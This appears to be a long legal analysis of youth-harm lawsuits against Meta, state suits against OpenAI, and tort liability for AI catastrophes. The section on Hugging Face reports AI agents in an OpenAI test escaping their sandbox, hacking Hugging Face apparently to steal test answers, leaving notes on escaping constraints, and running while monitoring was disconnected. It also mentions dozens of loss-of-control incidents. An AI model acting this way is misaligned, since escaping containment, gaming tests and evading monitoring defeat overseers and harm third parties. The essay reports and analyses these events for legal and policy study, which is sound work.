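In November 2025, two years after the Section 230 ruling, six school districts filed the 235-page *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The districts wanted compensation for their spending on students' mental health, and the companies had asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject their claims without a trial. The brief covers Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in turn, with sections on what each company knew. The section on Meta's knowledge of harm runs about 12 pages, and YouTube's about three. The districts' lawyers chose what to include, so the difference may reflect their priorities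 as much as the evidence.

The best-known documents in the filing concern Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen looked at what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and didn't publish the result. HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression* adds that the company internally attributed the findings to a "media narrative" about social media, while an employee insisted privately that they were valid. Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed.

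Meta's objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues also published a similar finding in 2020, from an experiment in which people left Facebook for four weeks. Project Mercury therefore adds only a little to the evidence that Facebook causes depression. It is much better evidence of what Meta knew, which a failure-to-warn claim requires and no outside researcher could have supplied.

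The study was five years old when the public read about it. Munene reports in *School Districts Accuse Meta of Suppressing Study* that the judge set a hearing for 26 January 2026 on the filing and on requests to unseal others, so more documents may have become public since.

The companies also argued that nobody could separate the harm done by the features still open to challenge from the harm done by content that Section 230 protects. The districts replied that they didn't have to rule out every other cause, and that the companies were ignoring the surviving claim about warnings.

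### The 2026 trials

The first bellwether trial took place before Kuhl in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a young woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. She had also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled on undisclosed terms shortly before the trial. Meta and YouTube went to trial, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came to court in February.

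The jury received the case on 13 March 2026 and reached a verdict on its ninth day of deliberations, after almost seven weeks of trial, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*. It found Meta and YouTube negligent. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The jurors assigned 70 per cent to Meta, so it owed $4.2 million and YouTube owed $1.8 million. MLex reports that the jury split ten to two, according to the plaintiff's lawyers. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so two more dissenters would have prevented the verdict.

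Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the $6 million award minuscule for companies worth trillions of dollars. But The Standard's *US jury finds Meta, YouTube liable in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that more than a thousand similar cases were pending. If 500 of those plaintiffs each won the same amount, the total would be $3 billion.

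It was the second such finding in two days, as ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) points out. On 24 March a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in the state's child safety case against the company.

Meta's largest case, which thirty-three states had filed jointly in federal court in 2023, was still awaiting trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial. She found real disputes about whether Meta had deceived the public, whether its design was harmful and what it knew about users under 13. She also ruled that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, if that law applied.

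The trial began on 18 August. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that in the first week jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from current and former employees who had designed Meta's platforms or studied how teenagers used its tools for cutting down their use. The states also planned to call Zuckerberg, but Meta settled on 26 August, before he testified.

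### What Meta agreed to

The deal requires Meta to pay the states $12.19 billion over ten years. The amount rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers doubted they would, because they weren't part of the case, but she approved the settlement the same day, saying she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak". ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* explains that the $18 billion in many headlines includes a separate agreement with Texas.

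Four of the states had been seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The guaranteed payment is about 6 per cent of that. If Meta had believed it had even a one in ten chance of owing the full amount, its expected loss would have been $20 billion. That is more than the guaranteed payment, so Meta had a good reason to settle, whatever it thought of the evidence.

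Meta also agreed to limit teenagers' daily use by default, block overnight use unless a parent allows it, check users' ages and accept an independent auditor, according to the California Attorney General's office. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 prevented the plaintiffs from suing over the lack of time limits and overnight blocks. The states got both by agreement, though a court might never have ordered them.

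The settlement gives later plaintiffs less help with their own cases. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement sets no legal standard of care outside the places that joined it. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the agreement doesn't release claims by individuals or school districts, and that thousands of those continue. Those plaintiffs can use the first week's testimony, but they will have to question Zuckerberg themselves. The main terms that California announced don't require Meta to publish its internal documents.

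The social media litigation took more than four and a half years to get this far:

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Early suit against Meta and Snap | January 2022 | – |
| Federal cases go to one judge | 6 October 2022 | About 9 months |
| First federal ruling on Section 230 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| School districts' brief on Project Mercury | 21 November 2025 | 24 months |
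| Los Angeles verdict | 25 March 2026 | 4 months |
| Ruling that sends the states' case to trial | June 2026 | About 3 months |
| States' trial begins | 18 August 2026 | About 2 months |
| Meta settles with the states | 26 August 2026 | 8 days |

The documents took the longest to come out, nearly four years after the early suit, although some of Meta's files had emerged sooner through Haugen and the states' complaint. If the ChatGPT cases moved at the same pace from the day the Raines sued, a comparable brief about OpenAI would appear in mid-2029. It might appear earlier, because many of the lawyers have handled similar cases and the families have only one main opponent, or not at all if OpenAI settles first.

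### The tobacco archive

A settlement can require the defendant to make documents public. Minnesota and a health insurer sued the big tobacco companies in 1994, forced them to hand over millions of pages and settled in May 1998, as the jury was about to begin deliberating. The settlement required the companies to keep a depository of those documents open to the public. That November they settled with 46 other states and agreed to put documents from the state lawsuits on public websites at their own expense. The University of California, San Francisco later built a searchable archive that now holds more than 14 million documents, and in 2006 a federal judge drew on the industry's internal files when she found that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. But these terms mostly covered documents the companies had already produced for the lawsuits. If Minnesota had settled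 after fifteen months, as Garcia did, there would have been far less to publish.

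## What do the state attorneys general add?

By early December 2026, at least ten American states had sued OpenAI through their attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers. Florida sued in June, eight states sued together on 14 October, and California followed on 16 November. Most of these suits repeat what families allege about suicides and delusions. But the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety in general, and the later suits cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company.

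### How a state's suit differs from a family's

A state can sue over what a company told the public, whereas a family has to prove that ChatGPT harmed a particular person. In Florida, a statement is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. If a company advertised that it tests its chatbot in month-long conversations but had only tested single replies, the state could sue without proving what caused anyone's suicide. A death would still be useful evidence that the advertisement was false.

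Such claims also avoid two of the defences that families face. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements.

The money is also calculated differently. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as one violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed a $1,250 penalty for each misleading brochure or other communication counted, and the state didn't have to prove that the implants had injured any particular patient.

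States can demand documents before they sue. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information about a wide range of topics, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). Alabama went further in August with its Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which contains 16 requests about the July incident and OpenAI's testing. They include the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and all documents about those concerns. OpenAI must also list anything it withholds as legally privileged. The Raines would like to see similar objections from the staff who worked on GPT-4o. But states often keep such material confidential while they investigate, and OpenAI can ask a judge to narrow the subpoena. Alabama was not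 among the states that sued in October.

When a state settles, it can insist that the company change its conduct, as the states did with Meta, or publish internal documents, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies. A family can ask for the same things, but the company only has to offer that family enough money to settle.

The states suing OpenAI are less certain to ask for publication. Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring outside lawyers for a contingent fee, which normally means a share of whatever they recover. Lawyers paid this way have little reason to accept less money in exchange for a public archive, although the attorney general should have the final say.

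States would also be better placed than the families if OpenAI ran out of money. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted about 80 injury and state suits against the company and argued that lawyers should now consider what would happen in a bankruptcy. That prospect is speculative, but a bankruptcy filing would automatically pause the families' suits. The states could continue to seek court orders protecting the public, though they couldn't collect penalties in the meantime.

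### Florida's case against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, has ten counts. Four are under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the health or safety of a whole community). Every count except fraudulent misrepresentation also names Altman personally. Florida prosecutors had separately opened a criminal investigation after reading the Florida State University gunman's chats, and it was still open when the state sued, according to the Florida Attorney General.

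Some of the statements Florida objects to are ordinary marketing, such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Florida says the free version does not check ages. It also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately while undermining safety in pursuit of profit. Much of the evidence for that allegation is about how OpenAI prepared for far more powerful AI.

Florida points out that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company whose investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, and in October 2025 it removed that limit. OpenAI can answer that it made these changes publicly and that its non-profit foundation still controls the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring, on conditions that included safety oversight.

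The other main example is OpenAI's promise to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, which Jan Leike co-led until he resigned. Florida alleges that the team got only 1 or 2 per cent, and quotes a researcher on the team as saying that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

These figures may not show a broken promise. Florida dates the pledge to 2022, but OpenAI announced it in July 2023. It applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and was to be met over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time, it promised 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If its total had grown to 250 units a year later, 5 units would be 2 per cent of the total, and the team would have been on schedule. OpenAI would still have to explain the old chips. Because it dissolved the team in May 2024, it would also need to show that other safety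 researchers got the rest of the promised computing power.

Florida argues in its design-defect claim that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT although they knew it could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity", and that such dangers outweigh the benefits. This argument is weak because Altman's 2015 remarks, which Florida quotes, were about future superhuman AI, while a jury would have to judge the chatbot that OpenAI released.

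Florida sued without OpenAI's internal files. It relies heavily on other people's lawsuits and on an April 2026 *New Yorker* article based on more than a hundred interviews. In May, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman in testimony for Elon Musk's case, and Florida quoted it within a month. Florida also alleges that Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. If so, even OpenAI's directors couldn't rely on what he told them about safety reviews, though misleading the board would not in itself mean misleading consumers.

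### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about a month after Florida went to court, an incident at OpenAI gave the other states a much better example. The company was testing how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, could hack. Fifteen attorneys general described the test in a letter to Altman dated 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, without the filters that normally stop OpenAI's models from pursuing high-risk hacking. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they exploited a software flaw to get online and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

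In its technical report, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. California later said that about 700 agents carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The attorneys general say that OpenAI did not learn its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

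The damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, though it may have meant its own customers. In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and said it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so they went against its wishes mainly in where they hacked. For anyone worried about catastrophic risk, the failure to notice the escape is at least as troubling as the escape itself. The attorneys general cite press reports of earlier warning signs, including an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected.

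The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. That demand could backfire, because developers use these tests to find out what a model could do for a criminal, and a company that kept building models without testing them would be more dangerous than one that kept testing.

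A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the incident on 29 September under California's computer crime law. The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

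### The eight October suits

Six of the eight states that sued on 14 October had signed the August letter: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska. The other two were Arizona and West Virginia. Each state sued in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

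The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. Like Florida, they say OpenAI used its non-profit status and its promise of computing power to keep up an appearance of safety. They add that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app served the same purpose. They also cite the Hugging Face incident to argue that OpenAI endangers people who never use ChatGPT. Idaho writes that the public has already suffered deaths and cyberattacks and now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

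Iowa's suit has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. This may be more important than Idaho's language, because a judge who dismissed Iowa's claims about teenagers would still have to rule on the agent count. If that count survives, Iowa can ask for test plans, monitoring records and staff objections that a family suing over a suicide would struggle to show were relevant.

According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A state judge would probably struggle to enforce such a restriction, since researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

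OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It said it was reviewing other cases of misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This timing could weaken the case for a court order, which depends on what the company does now, but it wouldn't excuse earlier violations. Common Sense Media, a group that rates products for children, said some of the new protections don't work as intended.

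### California's suit over the agents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, focuses on the agents. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it.

Bonta's most important allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He had served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before he sued. After more than a year in court, the families have nothing comparable from inside OpenAI. However, these are the state's figures, and the two totals may rest on different definitions of losing control. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

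California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That amount would be trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted a million Californians who had read misleading statements, the total would be $5 billion. The court orders Bonta wants may matter more than either sum.

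OpenAI objected that California was treating a problem known to all the leading AI developers as if it were OpenAI's alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI has a point that other developers share the problem. Four non-profits had sued five developers four days before Bonta sued, and their suit, in which Platkin LLP lists the incidents, also includes some involving Anthropic's models, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police. But other companies' accidents don't show that OpenAI told the truth about its own. Bonta's case is also more likely than the non-profits' to get to the stage where a court examines the facts, because private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the attorney general doesn't have to show any loss.

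### Other government action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case.

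States have also sued Character.AI. Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists Pennsylvania among the states suing OpenAI, but the complaint it links to appears to be against Character.AI.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Against | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kentucky | Character.AI | Suit over harm to children |
| May | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Suit |
| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI, Altman | Suit, back in state court since September |
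| June | Coalition of states | OpenAI | Request for information |
| 3 August | Fifteen states | OpenAI | Letter on the Hugging Face incident |
| August | Alabama | OpenAI | Subpoena |
| September | British Columbia | OpenAI | Suit |
| 14 October | Eight states | OpenAI | Separate suits in state courts |
| October | FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic | Subpoenas, then a demand for testimony from Anthropic executives |
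| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Suit over agent testing |

No court appears to have decided whether any of the states' claims against OpenAI are valid.

### What could defeat the states

The October suits are probably the clearest link so far between the injuries people blame on chatbots and the larger risks of AI. The states accuse OpenAI of claiming to test for safety but not doing it properly, and they make the same accusation in the cases of a suicidal teenager and an escaped agent. They can also sue over a near miss, which a family can't. But a judge could rule for Idaho on teenagers and medical advice without considering whether civilisation is at risk.

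The claims about OpenAI's general commitment to safety are the weakest. Courts don't punish vague boasts, known as puffery, because reasonable buyers don't rely on them. In 2000 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict Pizza Hut had won against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court found that the slogan was puffery by itself but became misleading alongside advertisements criticising rivals' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the slogan affected what customers bought.

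OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" sounds a lot like that slogan. The promise of 20 per cent is precise, but a broken promise usually counts as fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it. Few people also choose a chatbot because of its maker's research budget. The states will do better with statements of present fact. For example, if OpenAI implied that the 27 incidents were the full list, a court can check that against the company's records.

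OpenAI can also argue that consumer law doesn't reach its internal tests, since it never sold the escaped agents. It may say that its public statements about AI risk belong to a political debate, so the First Amendment protects them more strongly than advertisements. California's highest court rejected a similar argument from Nike in 2002, in an activist's lawsuit over the company's denials that its suppliers ran sweatshops. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but then dismissed the case without resolving it, so judges in Iowa or Idaho can rule differently from California's.

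Courts have split on public nuisance claims. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. But in 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. Bonta therefore has better precedent than attorneys general in some other states would, though OpenAI can argue that its new safeguards have already ended any nuisance.

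The agent claims could also disappear without a ruling. OpenAI could offer the eight states money and stronger protections for teenagers, which their voters would understand and value, in return for dropping all their claims. Iowa's count would then have given the states leverage in the negotiation, and OpenAI's records of its agent tests could stay private.

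## Would the legal rules carry over to a catastrophe?

No court has tried a case about mass deaths from AI, so lawyers can only predict how the rules at issue in the chatbot cases would apply to one. Two hypothetical disasters show the difficulties. In the first, a paying customer gets a chatbot to help him make a virus that kills a million people. In the second, a developer's own agents escape during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and shut down power stations and hospitals in several states.

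### Does it matter whether the AI is a product?

If judges decide that ChatGPT is a product, the families of epidemic victims could bring strict liability claims against the company that sold the customer his subscription, even if the victims never used the chatbot. California's highest court allowed bystanders to bring such claims in 1969, in a case about a new car that swerved into oncoming traffic.

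The same decision would probably not help victims of the escaped agents, because the developer never sold those agents to anyone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that product liability would also fail to cover cases in which thieves steal a model, and many in which a developer puts one online for anyone to download. Developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research, so the most dangerous model in existence may be one that nobody outside the company can buy.

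Negligence covers all these situations. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, calls it the only kind of tort liability (liability for wrongful injury) that clearly applies to AI developers today. After a catastrophe, a ruling on the families' negligence claims would probably be more useful than a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

### Victims who never used it

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. But judges make exceptions. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences, although some buyers will obviously drive badly. An AI developer could ask for a similar exception for what its customers do.

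The cases with third-party victims come closest to a catastrophe because judges will have to accept or reject that argument. Suzanne Adams and the people shot at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge had no contract with OpenAI and no conversations with ChatGPT that bore on their deaths. If a California appeal court held that OpenAI owed Adams nothing, a stranger who caught the virus would be very unlikely to win there. A ruling for her estate would help the stranger, but OpenAI could still point out that Adams lived with the user and that he allegedly talked to ChatGPT about her.

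Rulings about emotional dependence or minors carry over least. They depend on how a chatbot treated the person who was harmed, and on what that person's parents knew or could have done. A judge could find ChatGPT's age checks inadequate without considering how it should handle questions about viruses. Decisions on whether suicide breaks the chain of causation would be equally irrelevant to a catastrophe, because its victims would not have killed themselves.

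Much of the damage from a disaster may also fall outside the duty of care. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued over the customers they had lost. California's highest court unanimously rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had cost them only money. In the second disaster, the family of a hospital patient who died could sue for negligence, but a shop that closed for a month might recover nothing.

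Ramakrishnan would widen the duty to cover some financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. A chatbot case could establish this rule. His example is a model that talks sexually to a child, who suffers severe distress but no physical injury. Of all the rulings about minors, a ruling in a case like that is the one that might be useful after a cyberattack.

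### When somebody else commits the crime

In the epidemic, the developer would argue that the man who made the virus caused the deaths. Courts have accepted this argument after one American terrorist attack and rejected it after another.

Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that made the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1998, holding that the bombers' crime had broken the chain of causation. In 2003, a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks, including people on the ground, sue the airlines and Boeing. Hijacking was one of the dangers that airport screening and cockpit doors were supposed to guard against, so the hijackers' crime did not automatically excuse the companies.

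AI developers look more like the airlines, because they have publicly promised to reduce the risk of people misusing their models and they test for it. It would be odd for a company that built a filter against biological weapons to call a biological attack unforeseeable. But a court could see a chatbot that only explains ordinary chemistry as more like the fertiliser.

Ramakrishnan worries about holding developers responsible for too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into databases and steals from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would blame the developer for that. But he also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

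Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey had earlier written RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a guide for developers and policymakers that covers large-scale harm inflicted by models or by people using them. It concludes that developers who neglect leading safety practices could face substantial liability, but that courts in different states might treat misuse very differently. The Florida State University case may produce one of the first rulings on misuse. Whether that ruling would help decide lawsuits after an epidemic would depend on the judge's reasons, since ChatGPT is not accused of giving the gunman a capability he otherwise lacked.

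The case of the escaped agents would be simpler in this respect, because the developer would have no criminal to blame and California already bars developers from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

### Do executives' warnings prove foreseeability?

National Law Review predicts that developers can no longer win by saying "We couldn't have known", now that courts have grouped so many similar cases. That may be true of psychological harm, but a developer who knows that a chatbot might worsen someone's delusions doesn't necessarily know that it might help to start an epidemic. Judge Seeborg has already distinguished the risk of suicide from the risk of murder in the Soelberg case.

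Plaintiffs have better evidence from the developers themselves on catastrophic harm. In the nonprofits' suit of November 2026, Platkin LLP collects public warnings from the leaders of the companies it is suing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent and has warned of a large-scale biological attack. Elon Musk spoke of "civilization destruction". Mark Zuckerberg mentioned cybersecurity, biological risks and the need for humanity to keep control of superintelligence. A Google DeepMind paper said that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

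Courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements as evidence against it. The plaintiff needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Amodei's warning about biological attacks could therefore help victims of the epidemic in a case against Anthropic. Sam Altman's 2015 remarks about future superhuman AI, which Florida also quotes, are weaker evidence.

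A warning about a particular model would be much stronger evidence that the harm was foreseeable. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that without safeguards people could misuse the model's cybersecurity abilities to "cause serious damage". A victim of such misuse would need little more to prove foreseeability. But Anthropic gave this warning to explain the safeguards it had added, so the announcement would also help it argue that it had been careful.

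Foreseeability will therefore probably be one of the easier things to prove after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. OpenAI told the court in the Raines' case that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly. He thinks a company that admitted releasing a model it could neither predict nor control would risk punitive damages.

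There is a cost to using warnings in this way, because company lawyers may tell executives to stop giving them.

### What would a safer alternative have been?

The safer designs that families propose, such as age checks or ending conversations about suicide, would not have prevented either disaster. Comparing what a company did with what it could have done carries over better. Victims of the epidemic might say the company should have blocked certain questions or limited the model's full abilities to approved laboratories. Victims of the second disaster could say it should have isolated the test environment better or kept running the monitoring that staff had switched off.

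Negligence law lets a jury consider how a company tested and released a model, as well as how the company designed it. This is especially important when the developer has put the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) online, because anyone with some technical skill can then remove the safeguards. The developer also can't take the model back or correct a flaw it discovers later.

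Ramakrishnan argues that courts don't need to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In car cases, they look at the maker's policies, its decisions about what to sell and the accident rate. Courts also decide cases about human carelessness all the time without understanding how the brain works.

It is harder to show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. If a developer skipped a final month of testing, its victims would have to show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the company would have acted on the results. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this is so hard to prove that he would stop requiring proof of carelessness. Ramakrishnan instead expects judges to require less proof that the precaution would have mattered, as some have in failure-to-warn cases by presuming that people would have heeded a proper warning.

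Victims might not even be able to identify the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can log what users ask, but it has no log of what people do with a model they have downloaded. So, as Ramakrishnan notes, a developer may reduce its chance of being sued by letting people download a model, even though that is the more dangerous way to release it.

### The case for liability as a brake

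In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the main way of governing advanced AI because it directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers take risks whose harms fall mostly on other people. A company that expected to pay for the harm would slow down or spend more on safety, and no official would have to know in advance which precautions work.

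In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil says current law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and because it restricts punitive damages too much. He would address the first problem with strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, its owner has to pay even if the cage was good.

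Courts would have trouble applying this rule. They have generally refused to extend it to sellers of dangerous products such as guns, because the danger comes from how buyers use them. The rule also stops covering an activity once it becomes common, and many companies may soon have models with dangerous abilities. Weil's rule fits the escaped agents better, since the developer was running them itself.

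Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers don't receive all the benefits of AI, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful things. If a company had to pay every time a user misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it might make its chatbot refuse questions about doses, and other users would lose good advice. Weil would compensate developers with subsidies for beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the company's reason to refuse those particular questions. He seems right about everyday uses, but the objection is much weaker for a model that can help make a virus, because the information users would lose is worth little to most of them.

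They also disagree about harm that no known precaution could have prevented. Weil says negligence law can't help here, because a court can't name anything the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan says the court could find that the developer shouldn't have released the model at all, and cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use can be negligent. Ramakrishnan's account of the law is convincing, although a judge may be more reluctant to rule this way about an entire AI model than about a single drug.

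### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose that a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is:

$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion a year

If the company is worth $1 trillion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is:

$1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion a year

A precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would be an excellent bargain for the public but would cost the company three times what it saved. Even managers who weren't unusually greedy would have reason to reject it, because they can't lose more than the company has.

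Strict liability doesn't solve this problem and, Ramakrishnan argues, makes it worse. He describes a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent risk of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the less destructive release. Under a negligence rule, it has some reason to do so, because a jury that thought the company had been careful might find it not liable.

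Another of his examples can be used to test how far this goes. A company with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent risk of causing $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. In millions of dollars, the expected costs under strict liability are:

| Programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to the company | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
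| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The company would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for everyone. Under a negligence rule, if juries would clear any company with the advanced programme, that programme would cost the company only $50 million, less than the basic one, so it would pay for the improvement. But if juries insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would do better to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on his own figures the incentive is enough only for the advanced one.

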